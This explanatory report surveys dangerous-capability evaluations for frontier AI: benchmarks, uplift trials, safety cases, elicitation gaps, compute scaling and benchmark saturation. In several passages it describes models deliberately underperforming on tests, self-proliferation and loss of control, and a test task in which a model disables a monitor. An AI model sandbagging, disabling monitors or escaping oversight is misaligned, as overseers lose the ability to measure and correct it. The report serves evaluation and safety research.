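# The limits of dangerous-capability evaluations for advanced AI, and why experts disagree about their value

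## What are dangerous-capability evaluations for?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon, attacking a power grid, or keeping itself running where nobody can switch it off. Companies that build the most advanced models, called frontier models, run these tests before release, sometimes with help from outside experts or government institutes. They use the results to decide how heavily to guard a model and whether to release it.

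For several years, models usually failed dangerous-capability evaluations, and developers treated those failures as the reason release was safe. They reasoned that a model that can't help anyone build a weapon needs few safeguards. This argument gets weaker as models begin to pass the evaluations.

### What the tests measure

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) separated a model's capability (what it is able to do) from its propensity (what it tends to do). An obedient model can still be dangerous if terrorists give it orders, and a model that constantly ignores its instructions may do little damage if its abilities are limited. The paper's rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it has bad goals of its own. A capability test therefore sets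 the question of intent aside on purpose. By "extreme" the paper meant something like tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Not every impressive skill is a dangerous capability, though. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder that a would-be attacker has to climb. A state weapons programme starts near the top because it has staff, money and laboratories, while a lone amateur starts near the bottom. A model matters to the extent that it supplies rungs the attacker was missing. It can't supply all of them, since it may explain uranium enrichment very well but can't provide the centrifuges. On this view, whether a model is dangerous depends on who is using it and for what.

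People use "red-teaming" for two different kinds of testing, which causes a lot of confusion. In capability red-teaming, experts probe a model by hand to find the most dangerous things it can do, ideally on a version with the refusals removed. Safeguard testing means trying to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring that are supposed to stop a capable model from being misused. These differ because a chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still know a great deal about them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, makes the same distinction in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which places "maximal capability" evaluations before guardrails are added and safeguard evaluations afterwards.

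Testers evaluate a version of the model stripped of its safeguards, even though the public will never see that version, because the public may get at its abilities anyway. Users find jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of refusing), and anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can retrain it. For the same reason, testers put work into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training to draw out a model's best performance. If they put in too little effort, the results reflect that as much as the model's abilities.

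### Four ways to test

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, take the least time and labor of any form of evaluation. LAB-Bench, for example, scores models on practical biology research tasks. Once someone has written the questions, a computer can do nearly all the work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) estimates that an assessment built mostly on automated benchmarks takes days, so developers can repeat it on every new model, and even during training.

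Expert red-teaming costs more, since it uses up the time of people who are scarce. A virologist, say, might spend several sessions asking a low-refusal model to troubleshoot a failed step in growing a virus, and then judge whether the advice would really have helped. Frontier Model Forum estimates anywhere from a few days to a couple of weeks for assessments that mix this kind of probing with other tests, and longer if something worrying turns up. What the virologist finds is an existence proof. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out that red-teaming by itself can't show whether the model makes non-experts in general more dangerous than a search engine already does. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

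That requires an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes "uplift" as commonly meaning the change in what people can do that comes from having AI access. The largest public trial in a physical biology laboratory shows how much work such a trial can take. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either chatbots and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, beforehand, in how to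 use a chatbot. They had to pick the right chemicals from an inventory padded with irrelevant ones. Full attendance would take nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time, not counting the time staff spent supervising the laboratory and judging the results.

Trials on paper are easier to run, but they still take a lot of work. Gupta and colleagues, working mostly at Amazon, asked non-experts to write attack plans covering all four kinds of weapon. Some participants used the model from the start, some planned without it, and some planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second, so that the researchers could separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Separate pools of technical and operational experts then scored each plan stage by stage, without knowing who had used the model. The Frontier Model Forum calls studies of this sort extremely resource intensive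 and doubts that developers can run one for every model. It suggests running them periodically instead and applying the results to similar models.

The remaining form, the autonomous agent task, can be run without human participants. Testers give the model tools such as a web browser or a command line, set it a goal, and see whether it achieves it. The standard cyber example is a "capture the flag" challenge, a hacking puzzle in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024), a talk about Google DeepMind's tests, describes less conventional tasks, such as building a product that people would pay for, or raising donations by editing a podcast so that a celebrity seems to ask for them. Running such a task takes computing time, but people still have to build the environment and, where testers want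 a comparison, skilled people have to attempt the same task.

### From a test result to a decision

Nearly all of this testing falls into a few domains. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. The three most common concerns in those policies are biological weapons, often grouped with chemical ones; cyberattacks; and the automation of AI research. Automated research is a concern because a model able to do the work of AI researchers could speed up AI development and bring the other dangers forward before anyone has prepared. Several policies add some version of loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts outside human oversight, for instance by copying itself to other servers and earning money to pay for them.

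Within a domain, a developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says stronger safeguards are needed. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is roughly the point at which a model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model that reaches it must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. The higher "Critical" threshold covers abilities such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and a model that reaches it must have safeguards while it is still under development.

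Then the developer tests, usually starting with whatever is cheap. Frontier Model Forum describes a rough sequence:

- If benchmarks show that the new model is clearly weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, testing can stop there.
- If not, testers look for bottlenecks, the particular skills that experts think stand between an amateur and a disaster, and check whether the model supplies them.
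- If no bottleneck remains, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution, or simulate a large part of the whole scenario, which for biology may mean an uplift trial.

In practice the steps overlap, and developers may deliberately send more models for further testing than need it, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

A promise like this is an if-then commitment. If a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place before the developer goes further. These commitments are attractive partly because people who disagree about when models will be able to do X, or whether they ever will, can still agree today on what should happen if they can. Under most of the twelve policies, a developer whose protections aren't ready is also supposed to stop deployment and, under eight of them, development as well.

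### Where the practice came from

In May 2023, when models were far less capable than they are now, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes proposed using tests for extreme risks to inform decisions about training and release. Their list of capabilities was broader than the one most companies later adopted, and included deception, political strategy and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested). They also wanted developers to delay or pause a training run if the results were worrying, well before deciding whether to release the model.

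METR introduced the idea of a company policy built around such tests the same year, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (most recently revised in 2026). The UK government described an early official version in its guidance on emerging safety processes, in which companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each, and be prepared to pause if those protections weren't in place. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. METR's original *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when sixteen companies at the AI summit in Seoul promised to write them in May 2024.

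Google DeepMind also assembled one of the first broad test suites. Phuong said in July 2024 that it covered hacking, persuasion, self-proliferation (whether a model could keep itself running and funded, along with some machine-learning tasks) and self-reasoning. In one self-reasoning task, the model had to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocked swear words, so it had to work out that the monitor was there and disable it. Phuong said none of the tests was yet hard enough for a pass to justify drastic action. She also said that scores on most of them had risen by about 20% in the two or three months between two Gemini models, and that a few weeks of deliberate elicitation had added roughly another 30%.

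Some of this is no longer voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they set and assess capability thresholds, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define risk tiers by model capabilities. According to the text that METR reproduces, they must include at least one tier the model has not reached.

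### The inability argument

How does a failed test become a reason to release a model? Here the field borrowed a tool from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the first ones in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The simplest safety case for an AI model is the inability argument, the claim that the model is safe to release because it can't do the dangerous thing. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, spelled out what such an argument has to assume. In slightly simplified form:

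1. Experts have worked out the ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe if nothing held the model back.
2. They have designed safe stand-in tasks ("proxy tasks"), chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out any of those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training aimed at passing them.
4. That extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
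5. The model will stay unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as other people modify it.
6. The experts are about as good at thinking up harmful plans as the real attackers, and the model, would be.

*Therefore* the model cannot cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting.

Evaluators use proxy tasks because nobody should test a model's ability to make a bioweapon by having it make one. Clymer and colleagues give examples such as scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development and, for a model that might support itself online, setting up an account on a website for paid odd jobs.

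*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to enable serious cyberattacks. The argument starts from the easiest route to serious harm, such as a model helping a technical non-expert break into critical infrastructure with the skill of an apprentice security professional. If the model can't do that, it probably can't do anything harder. The developer uses capture-the-flag puzzles as proxy tasks and has to give evidence that they track real hacking skill. But this only works for attacks that somebody can describe in advance, so for new kinds of attack the safety case depends on monitoring for them after release and responding quickly.

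Inability arguments are only one way to argue that a model is safe. Clymer and colleagues compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like arguing that the robber is an infant. The alternatives are to argue that he is in jail (control), that he doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or that the head of a reliable security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). In late 2024 developers were still relying largely on inability arguments, as Goemans and colleagues observed, although *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already predicted that this would not last.

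Evaluators use "rule-out" for showing that a model is below a capability threshold and "rule-in" for showing that it is above one. A rule-in is easier because a developer only has to show the model succeeding at a range of well-chosen tasks. A rule-out needs all six premises to hold, including the ones about elicitation and other people's ingenuity, and a low score directly supports only the third premise.

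## Why does failing to find a capability prove so little?

When a model succeeds at a dangerous task, testers know it can do that task. But they can't tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the ability or their tests failed to draw it out.

An evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but no firm upper bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds a wider argument on this asymmetry. It points out that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out a model's full ability. Further training, better tools or a new style of prompting could let the model succeed where it failed before, and testers can't try methods that nobody has invented yet.

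Even the lower bound applies only to tasks like the ones tested. If a model gets 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions right, testers can expect it to get roughly 60% of similar questions right. But real attacks differ from test questions, and a model might do considerably better outside the test than in it.

### From 5% to 100% with the same model

Barnett and Thiergart's main example dates from 2024 and involves CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark that included buffer-overflow tasks. In a buffer overflow, an attacker feeds a program more data than it has set aside memory for, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored 5%. Meta's researchers concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt this kind of hacking soon.

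Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model had to read a whole source file and reply at once with the exact input that would break the program, without writing out any reasoning. Human security researchers instead form a guess, try it, look at what happened and try again. So Glazunov and Brand gave the same model room to reason, a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and up to sixteen steps per attempt. Its score rose to 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten.

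Extra attempts alone don't explain the jump, since GPT-4 Turbo reached only 20% with twenty tries at Meta's original prompt. The prompt's wording also mattered, because the models hadn't been told to find and exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, rose from 26% to as much as 72% over twenty attempts.

However, the tools barely helped the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 21% with them and 19% without. Elicitation can't bring out an ability that isn't there, and a model has to be fairly capable before it can use a debugger. A crude test therefore understates the abilities of strong models the most, and those are the models people worry about. Glazunov and Brand also warned against reading too much into the perfect score. Every puzzle was a small program that contained a bug, but much of real security research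 is working out where to look.

### What a bigger budget reveals

The more recent evidence is about computing budget. To keep tests affordable, evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) a model can use on each task. For a long time this limit hardly mattered, because models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help.

That changed for hacking tasks with the models released from November 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the tests with Irregular, which has its own private set of cyber evaluations. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute warned that a model that succeeds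 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of larger token budgets on models' time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

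The likely reason is that longer tasks take more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time a human would need. A model uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's job, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

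Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. When AISI tested the past year's models with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper. A developer who tests every model with the same low token limit will underestimate both each model's ability and the rate of progress.

More inference compute raises scores much more in some domains than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with budgets well above the published norm. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. All ten models that attempted the hacking puzzles were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens.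 But on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, scores rose by less than half a point.

AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. Feedback helped in the McFadyen experiments, where models gained about 15 points on Humanity's Last Exam when testers told them whether each answer was right, and about 8 when they didn't. A hacker gets such feedback automatically, because the exploit either works or doesn't, whereas someone trying to grow a virus may wait days for it. So small computing budgets probably lead testers to underestimate models more in cyber than in biology, though nobody has shown this directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

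Even within cybersecurity, higher spending helps more on some tasks than others. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), models did better at attack puzzles as spending rose, but hardly improved on a defensive benchmark that required them to investigate an intrusion. On that benchmark, the extra money often paid for more database searches after the model had already missed the important clue.

All this makes a single score hard to interpret. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a claim about a model's capabilities as really a claim about the testing setup if it leaves out how testers elicited those capabilities.

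### Warning signs that may not come

Even if tests can't show that a dangerous ability is absent, they may give early warning. Developers look for precursor capabilities, milder skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a model will presumably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden back door. If a model lacks the precursors, the developer assumes it can keep improving the model for a while before testing again. People call this margin a safety buffer, and the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies explicitly relied on it.

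In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) listed four conditions for the buffer to work. The precursors must be necessary for the dangerous ability. Testers must be able to elicit them, which raises the original problem again one stage earlier. The gap between the precursors and the dangerous ability must be wide enough for at least one round of testing to fall within it. And the developer must track everything that makes models better, including data and algorithms as well as computing power. They thought developers might manage the tracking, but saw no rigorous way to establish that the precursors are necessary or that the gap is wide enough.

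If the gap between a precursor ability and the dangerous one is narrower than expected, a model can go from harmless to dangerous between two scheduled tests. Testing more often would help with that, but not if the dangerous ability arrived without the precursor or at the same time. The two could arrive together if a third factor produced both. For example, a better elicitation method might unlock both at once without any new training.

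Capability estimates can also jump between versions of a model with the same name. AISI had already described one version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview when it reported on a newer one in May 2026. The newer version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Discovering a dangerous capability late is worse for some risks than for others. A developer worried about public misuse can in principle finish training, test the model thoroughly and then decide not to release it, as long as nobody steals it first. But if the model itself might act against its developers, training it and using it inside the company could already be dangerous.

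### Threats that nobody thought to test

The inability argument also assumes that testers know what to look for, which Barnett and Thiergart doubt. For instance, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that specialists have missed. The proxy tasks have a similar weakness, since a model might be able to cause the harm without the skill they measure.

Some of these gaps exist because they have been neglected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. More work would help with these problems, but it would help less with attacks that only an unusually capable model would think of.

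### How much a clean result should reassure

A test that finds no dangerous capability is still some evidence of safety. How much depends on the prior, which is the probability before the test that the model was dangerous, and the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous models the test would fail to catch. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two.

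Suppose that there are 100 models and 20 of them are dangerous, so the prior is 20%. The test misses 10% of dangerous models, and (to keep things simple) a harmless model never triggers it. The test catches 18 of the dangerous models and misses 2. All 80 harmless models get a clean result too. That makes 82 clean results, of which 2 belong to dangerous models, so a model with a clean result still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. With *p* for the prior and *m* for the miss rate, the formula is:

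P(dangerous, given a clean result) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

These numbers are invented, but it's worth seeing what happens when they change:

| Prior | Miss rate | Dangerous models among the clean results | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2 of 82 | 2.4% |
| 20% | 60% | 12 of 92 | 13% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 of 46 | 13% |
| 60% | 60% | 36 of 76 | 47% |

The test result is the same in every row. In the top row, it is close to an all-clear. In the bottom row, it lowers the developer's estimate of the chance of danger only slightly, from 60% to 47%.

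The odds of danger after a clean result are the odds beforehand multiplied by the miss rate. Raising the prior from 20% to 60% multiplies those odds by six (from 1:4 to 3:2 beforehand), and so does raising the miss rate from 10% to 60%. If both happen, the odds of danger after a clean result are 36 times higher.

Both the prior and the miss rate tend to rise as models improve. The prior rises because better models can do more things, including harmful ones. AISI reported that the best models could do apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years of experience, in 2025. The miss rate can rise because testers with a fixed budget miss more of what newer models can do, and because tests that match these models' abilities take longer to build and cost more to run. A sufficiently capable model might also recognize a test and underperform on purpose.

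There's a reasonable case that the miss rate won't rise, though. Barnett and Thiergart themselves allow that future models' abilities may be easier to elicit, since developers increasingly train models to work as agents and they may need less special tooling. A commenter on the LessWrong post *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* guesses that the gap between tested and true ability has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) already draws out most of what is easy to reach. The commenter excludes messy real-world tasks where success is hard to check. The guess also covers only tests that use the same computing budget as training, so it is compatible with AISI's results, which come from raising the budget.

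### What gaps in testing do to a risk estimate

The Bayes example takes the miss rate as given. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what determines that rate.

Picture a scale of danger from 0 to 10. The best AI system has some true level on that scale, *y*, which nobody can see directly. Each test looks for danger at a particular level, and a system can trigger only the tests at or below its own level. The testers' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which any test has gone off. By construction, then, the estimate can be too low but never too high. How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests at each level, *r*. The chance that the testers detect nothing above some level *a* is:

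P(*ŷ* ≤ *a*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *a* to *y*

The chance of missing the danger falls as the total sensitivity of the tests between level *a* and the system's true level increases.

If the capability threshold is 5 and systems improve to 10, a steady sensitivity of 0.5 per unit of danger adds up to 2.5, and the chance of never noticing that a system has crossed the threshold is e^−2.5, or about 8%. If the testers run out of money for hard tests and sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the total is only 0.9, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40%. That chance can exceed 80% if the threshold itself lies in the thinly tested region.

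Gaps in testing also make the estimate less accurate over time. With steady testing, the estimate stays a roughly constant distance below the true level of danger, two units in this example. Once tests become sparse, the estimate starts to stall while the systems keep improving, so the error grows with each advance. Someone who saw only the test results might conclude that the danger had leveled off.

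More sensitive tests also shorten the delay in noticing a crossing. Bova and colleagues compared two steady testing regimes, one four times as sensitive as the other, and found an expected delay of 0.5 time steps with the more sensitive regime and 1.5 with the less sensitive one.

In Bova and colleagues' model, putting all the effort into testing for the most dangerous levels backfires, because testers then see almost nothing as capabilities rise towards those levels and may be unprepared when a test finally detects danger. They recommend splitting a limited budget between tests close to the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. They also expect commercial pressure to interfere, since a company racing a competitor has less time to build hard tests, and staff working to a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm.

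The percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because the model puts all danger on one scale and assumes there are no false alarms, and nobody has measured *r* for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues examined published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that they couldn't infer the sensitivities from them. The model is still useful for showing that a set of tests can track danger well for years and then stop tracking it at the level where the answer matters most.

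### Do testers only have to beat the attackers?

To rule out misuse, evaluators only need to know what realistic attackers could get out of a model, which is much easier than finding out everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. If testers who are better than attackers at finding and exploiting dangerous uses still can't do harm with the model, attackers probably can't either.

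Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* develops the reply with the example of a developer that hires 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse its model. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try the same thing, and each is probably more skilled. If someone outside the company publishes a better way of getting results from the model, the contractors can rerun the tests with it. As long as the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can respond to what they find.

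Unlike ordinary users, evaluators can also remove the model's refusals, train it further, and keep raising its budget until its score stops climbing. AISI is trying to work out how large that budget has to be. A score that has levelled off is much better evidence that the model lacks a capability than a single low score, although McFadyen and colleagues caution that it may reflect the limits of the setup, such as the available tools, as well as those of the model.

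None of this gives a guarantee, but developers may not need one. A participant in the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* conceded that strict guarantees are out of reach and argued for probabilistic ones. Evaluators would estimate a 95% range for what a model could do with better elicitation, and the developer would treat the model differently if the top of that range crossed the threshold.

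The reply is convincing for amateurs and small groups who use a closed model to pursue threats that specialists understand, but only if testers make the effort. A run with 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because testers run many tasks many times, whereas an attacker may need only one success. A company that stops its tests at 2.5 million tokens may be testing with fewer tokens than an amateur could afford. Companies also don't always show that their testing matches what attackers could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company for listing its elicitation methods without connecting them to the abilities of real attackers.

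A state may be able to get more out of a model than its testers can. Intelligence services have money and expertise, and outsiders can't easily find out how good they are. They may also be able to steal a model's weights, and then the testers would no longer be the only people who could retrain it. Barnett and Thiergart note that a state might not bother with a model that is no better than its own experts. It would have more reason to invest in one that offered new abilities or made attacks much cheaper.

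Ruling out a capability is even harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Testers would have to anticipate what the whole research community might get the model to do, including with methods that don't exist yet, and the developer can't take the model back if one of those methods works. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, notes that people have repeatedly drawn hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

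The reply doesn't apply when the worry is the model acting on its own, because there is no human attacker to outdo and testers have to get close to the model's true limit. Further training can help if people can demonstrate the task or recognize a good attempt, but Redwood Research describes several ways it could fall short. A model's best strategy may look nothing like a human's, in which case teaching it to imitate people could make it perform worse. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as humans did. There may also be too few examples to learn from. With ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, a model could hold back on a single test task and the training might never correct it. Testers would have no examples at all for abilities that people lack, such as finding a kind of software flaw that no human has discovered.

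## What happens when models outgrow the tests?

When a model fails a test, testers still don't know how much it could do with more help. When all the best models score near the maximum, testers can no longer use the test to tell them apart, which researchers call saturation. A high score still shows that a model has the skill being measured, but it gives almost no information about how far the model's abilities extend beyond that.

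### How a test runs out of information

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational and psychological testing, puts numbers on this. It places models and questions on a single scale. If a model has ability *θ* and a question has difficulty *b*, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The number *a* is the question's sharpness, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. With *a* = 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. The information that the question gives about the model's ability is:

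I = *a*²P(1 − P)

This is largest when the result is a coin flip and shrinks towards zero as the result becomes predictable. Someone who already knows that a model will get a question right learns nothing by asking it. With *a* = 1, the numbers look like this:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed to match 100 at the right difficulty |
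|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 127 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 3,760 |

Information adds up across questions, so testers can in principle make up for easy questions by asking more of them. But the last row shows how quickly this becomes impractical.

Near the top of a test's range, large differences in ability also produce only small differences in score. Suppose a test has 100 equally difficult questions, and two models have abilities five and seven units above that difficulty. The stronger model's odds of answering any question correctly are more than seven times better, yet the expected scores are 99.3 and 99.9. One mistake in the answer key would change a model's score by more than that gap.

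Writing sharper questions doesn't prevent this. A question with *a* = 2 gives four times as much peak information as one with *a* = 1, but for a model three units above the question's difficulty, it gives only about 0.01, against 0.045 for the blunter question. Very hard questions don't solve the problem either. The formula is symmetrical, so a question five units too hard gives as little information as one five units too easy. Testers need questions near the models' current ability, which keeps changing.

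How much saturation matters for a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on where the capability threshold is. If the threshold is well below the level of the hardest questions, a near-perfect score means the model has crossed it, provided the test measures the right skill. If the threshold is above that level, every model could score 99% and the developer still wouldn't know which had crossed it. For example, a perfect score on a virology test for graduate students might suggest that a model can help a novice, but it wouldn't show whether the model could help an expert design a new pathogen.

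### How many benchmarks have saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, many of which appear regularly in developers' reports. These benchmarks test general abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, so the results are only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations.

For each benchmark, the researchers took the five best scores and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance alone might produce. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the actual gap divided by its standard error. An index close to 1 means that the scores don't reliably distinguish the top models. On a benchmark of 400 questions where the best model scores 95%, the index is about 0.86 if the fifth-best scores 92%, and about 0.11 if it scores 80%.

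Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. Age only partly explained saturation, since about 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years had already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

The count of 29 is uncertain because the index depends on how much noise the researchers assume. By default, they treat 400 questions as if they were only 20, so that huge benchmarks don't distort the comparison. When they changed that assumption, more than three quarters of the benchmarks moved to a different one of the five saturation categories, although the ranking hardly changed. The index can also be high when the top models all have similarly low scores, which may mean that they are stuck rather than that they have mastered the task.

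The study also examined what might make a benchmark last longer. Benchmarks with more questions had more room to separate models, and those written by experts seemed to hold up better than others of similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so that comparison is weak. In slides presenting the work, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warned that fixed lists of benchmarks in AI governance may be especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update them as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

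Biology tests show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the publicly described biorisk benchmarks had all saturated rapidly, including ones whose designers had worked hard to mimic practical laboratory work. In the August 2026 RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues used item response theory to analyze individual tasks rather than overall scores. They found that many tasks no longer gave useful information, but a harder set still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks.

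These findings are compatible, since a benchmark's overall score can level off while its hardest questions are still informative. On a test with 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, a new model might get all the easy questions right, as its predecessor did, and 7 of the hard ones instead of 2. The overall score would rise only from 92 to 97, which looks like a plateau, but the score on the hard questions would more than triple. Scoring the hard questions separately would reveal this jump. However, those questions also stop being informative once models can answer them, and the RAND result suggests that this is now happening.

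### The hacking tests that one model exhausted

Saturation is furthest along in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports results on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic ran 35 of them, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts. The company concluded that Cybench no longer gives enough information about frontier models, and Mythos Preview had also saturated nearly all of its other tests of this kind. Anthropic added that some Cybench scores might differ from earlier reports because it had found correct solutions that were graded as wrong, an error that matters when scores are close to the maximum.

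Harder tests still left some room for improvement. In CyberGym, a model gets a general description of a known flaw in real open-source software and must reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, up from 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

Anthropic also built a new test from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser but had turned into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In the new test, the model started from one of 50 categories of crash, with some of the browser's defenses removed, and tried to take control. Mythos Preview did so very reliably. But almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from, so a test with 50 starting points was in effect much smaller.

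When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, improved. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet could recognize the two bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the other bugs more thoroughly once those two were gone. Removing the parts of a test that strong models find easy therefore doesn't always make the test harder.

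Outside testers found some limits. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, but it failed on a simulation of industrial control systems. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox (an isolated computer environment). These limits may not last long, because a newer version of the model had completed AISI's Cooling Tower simulation by May.

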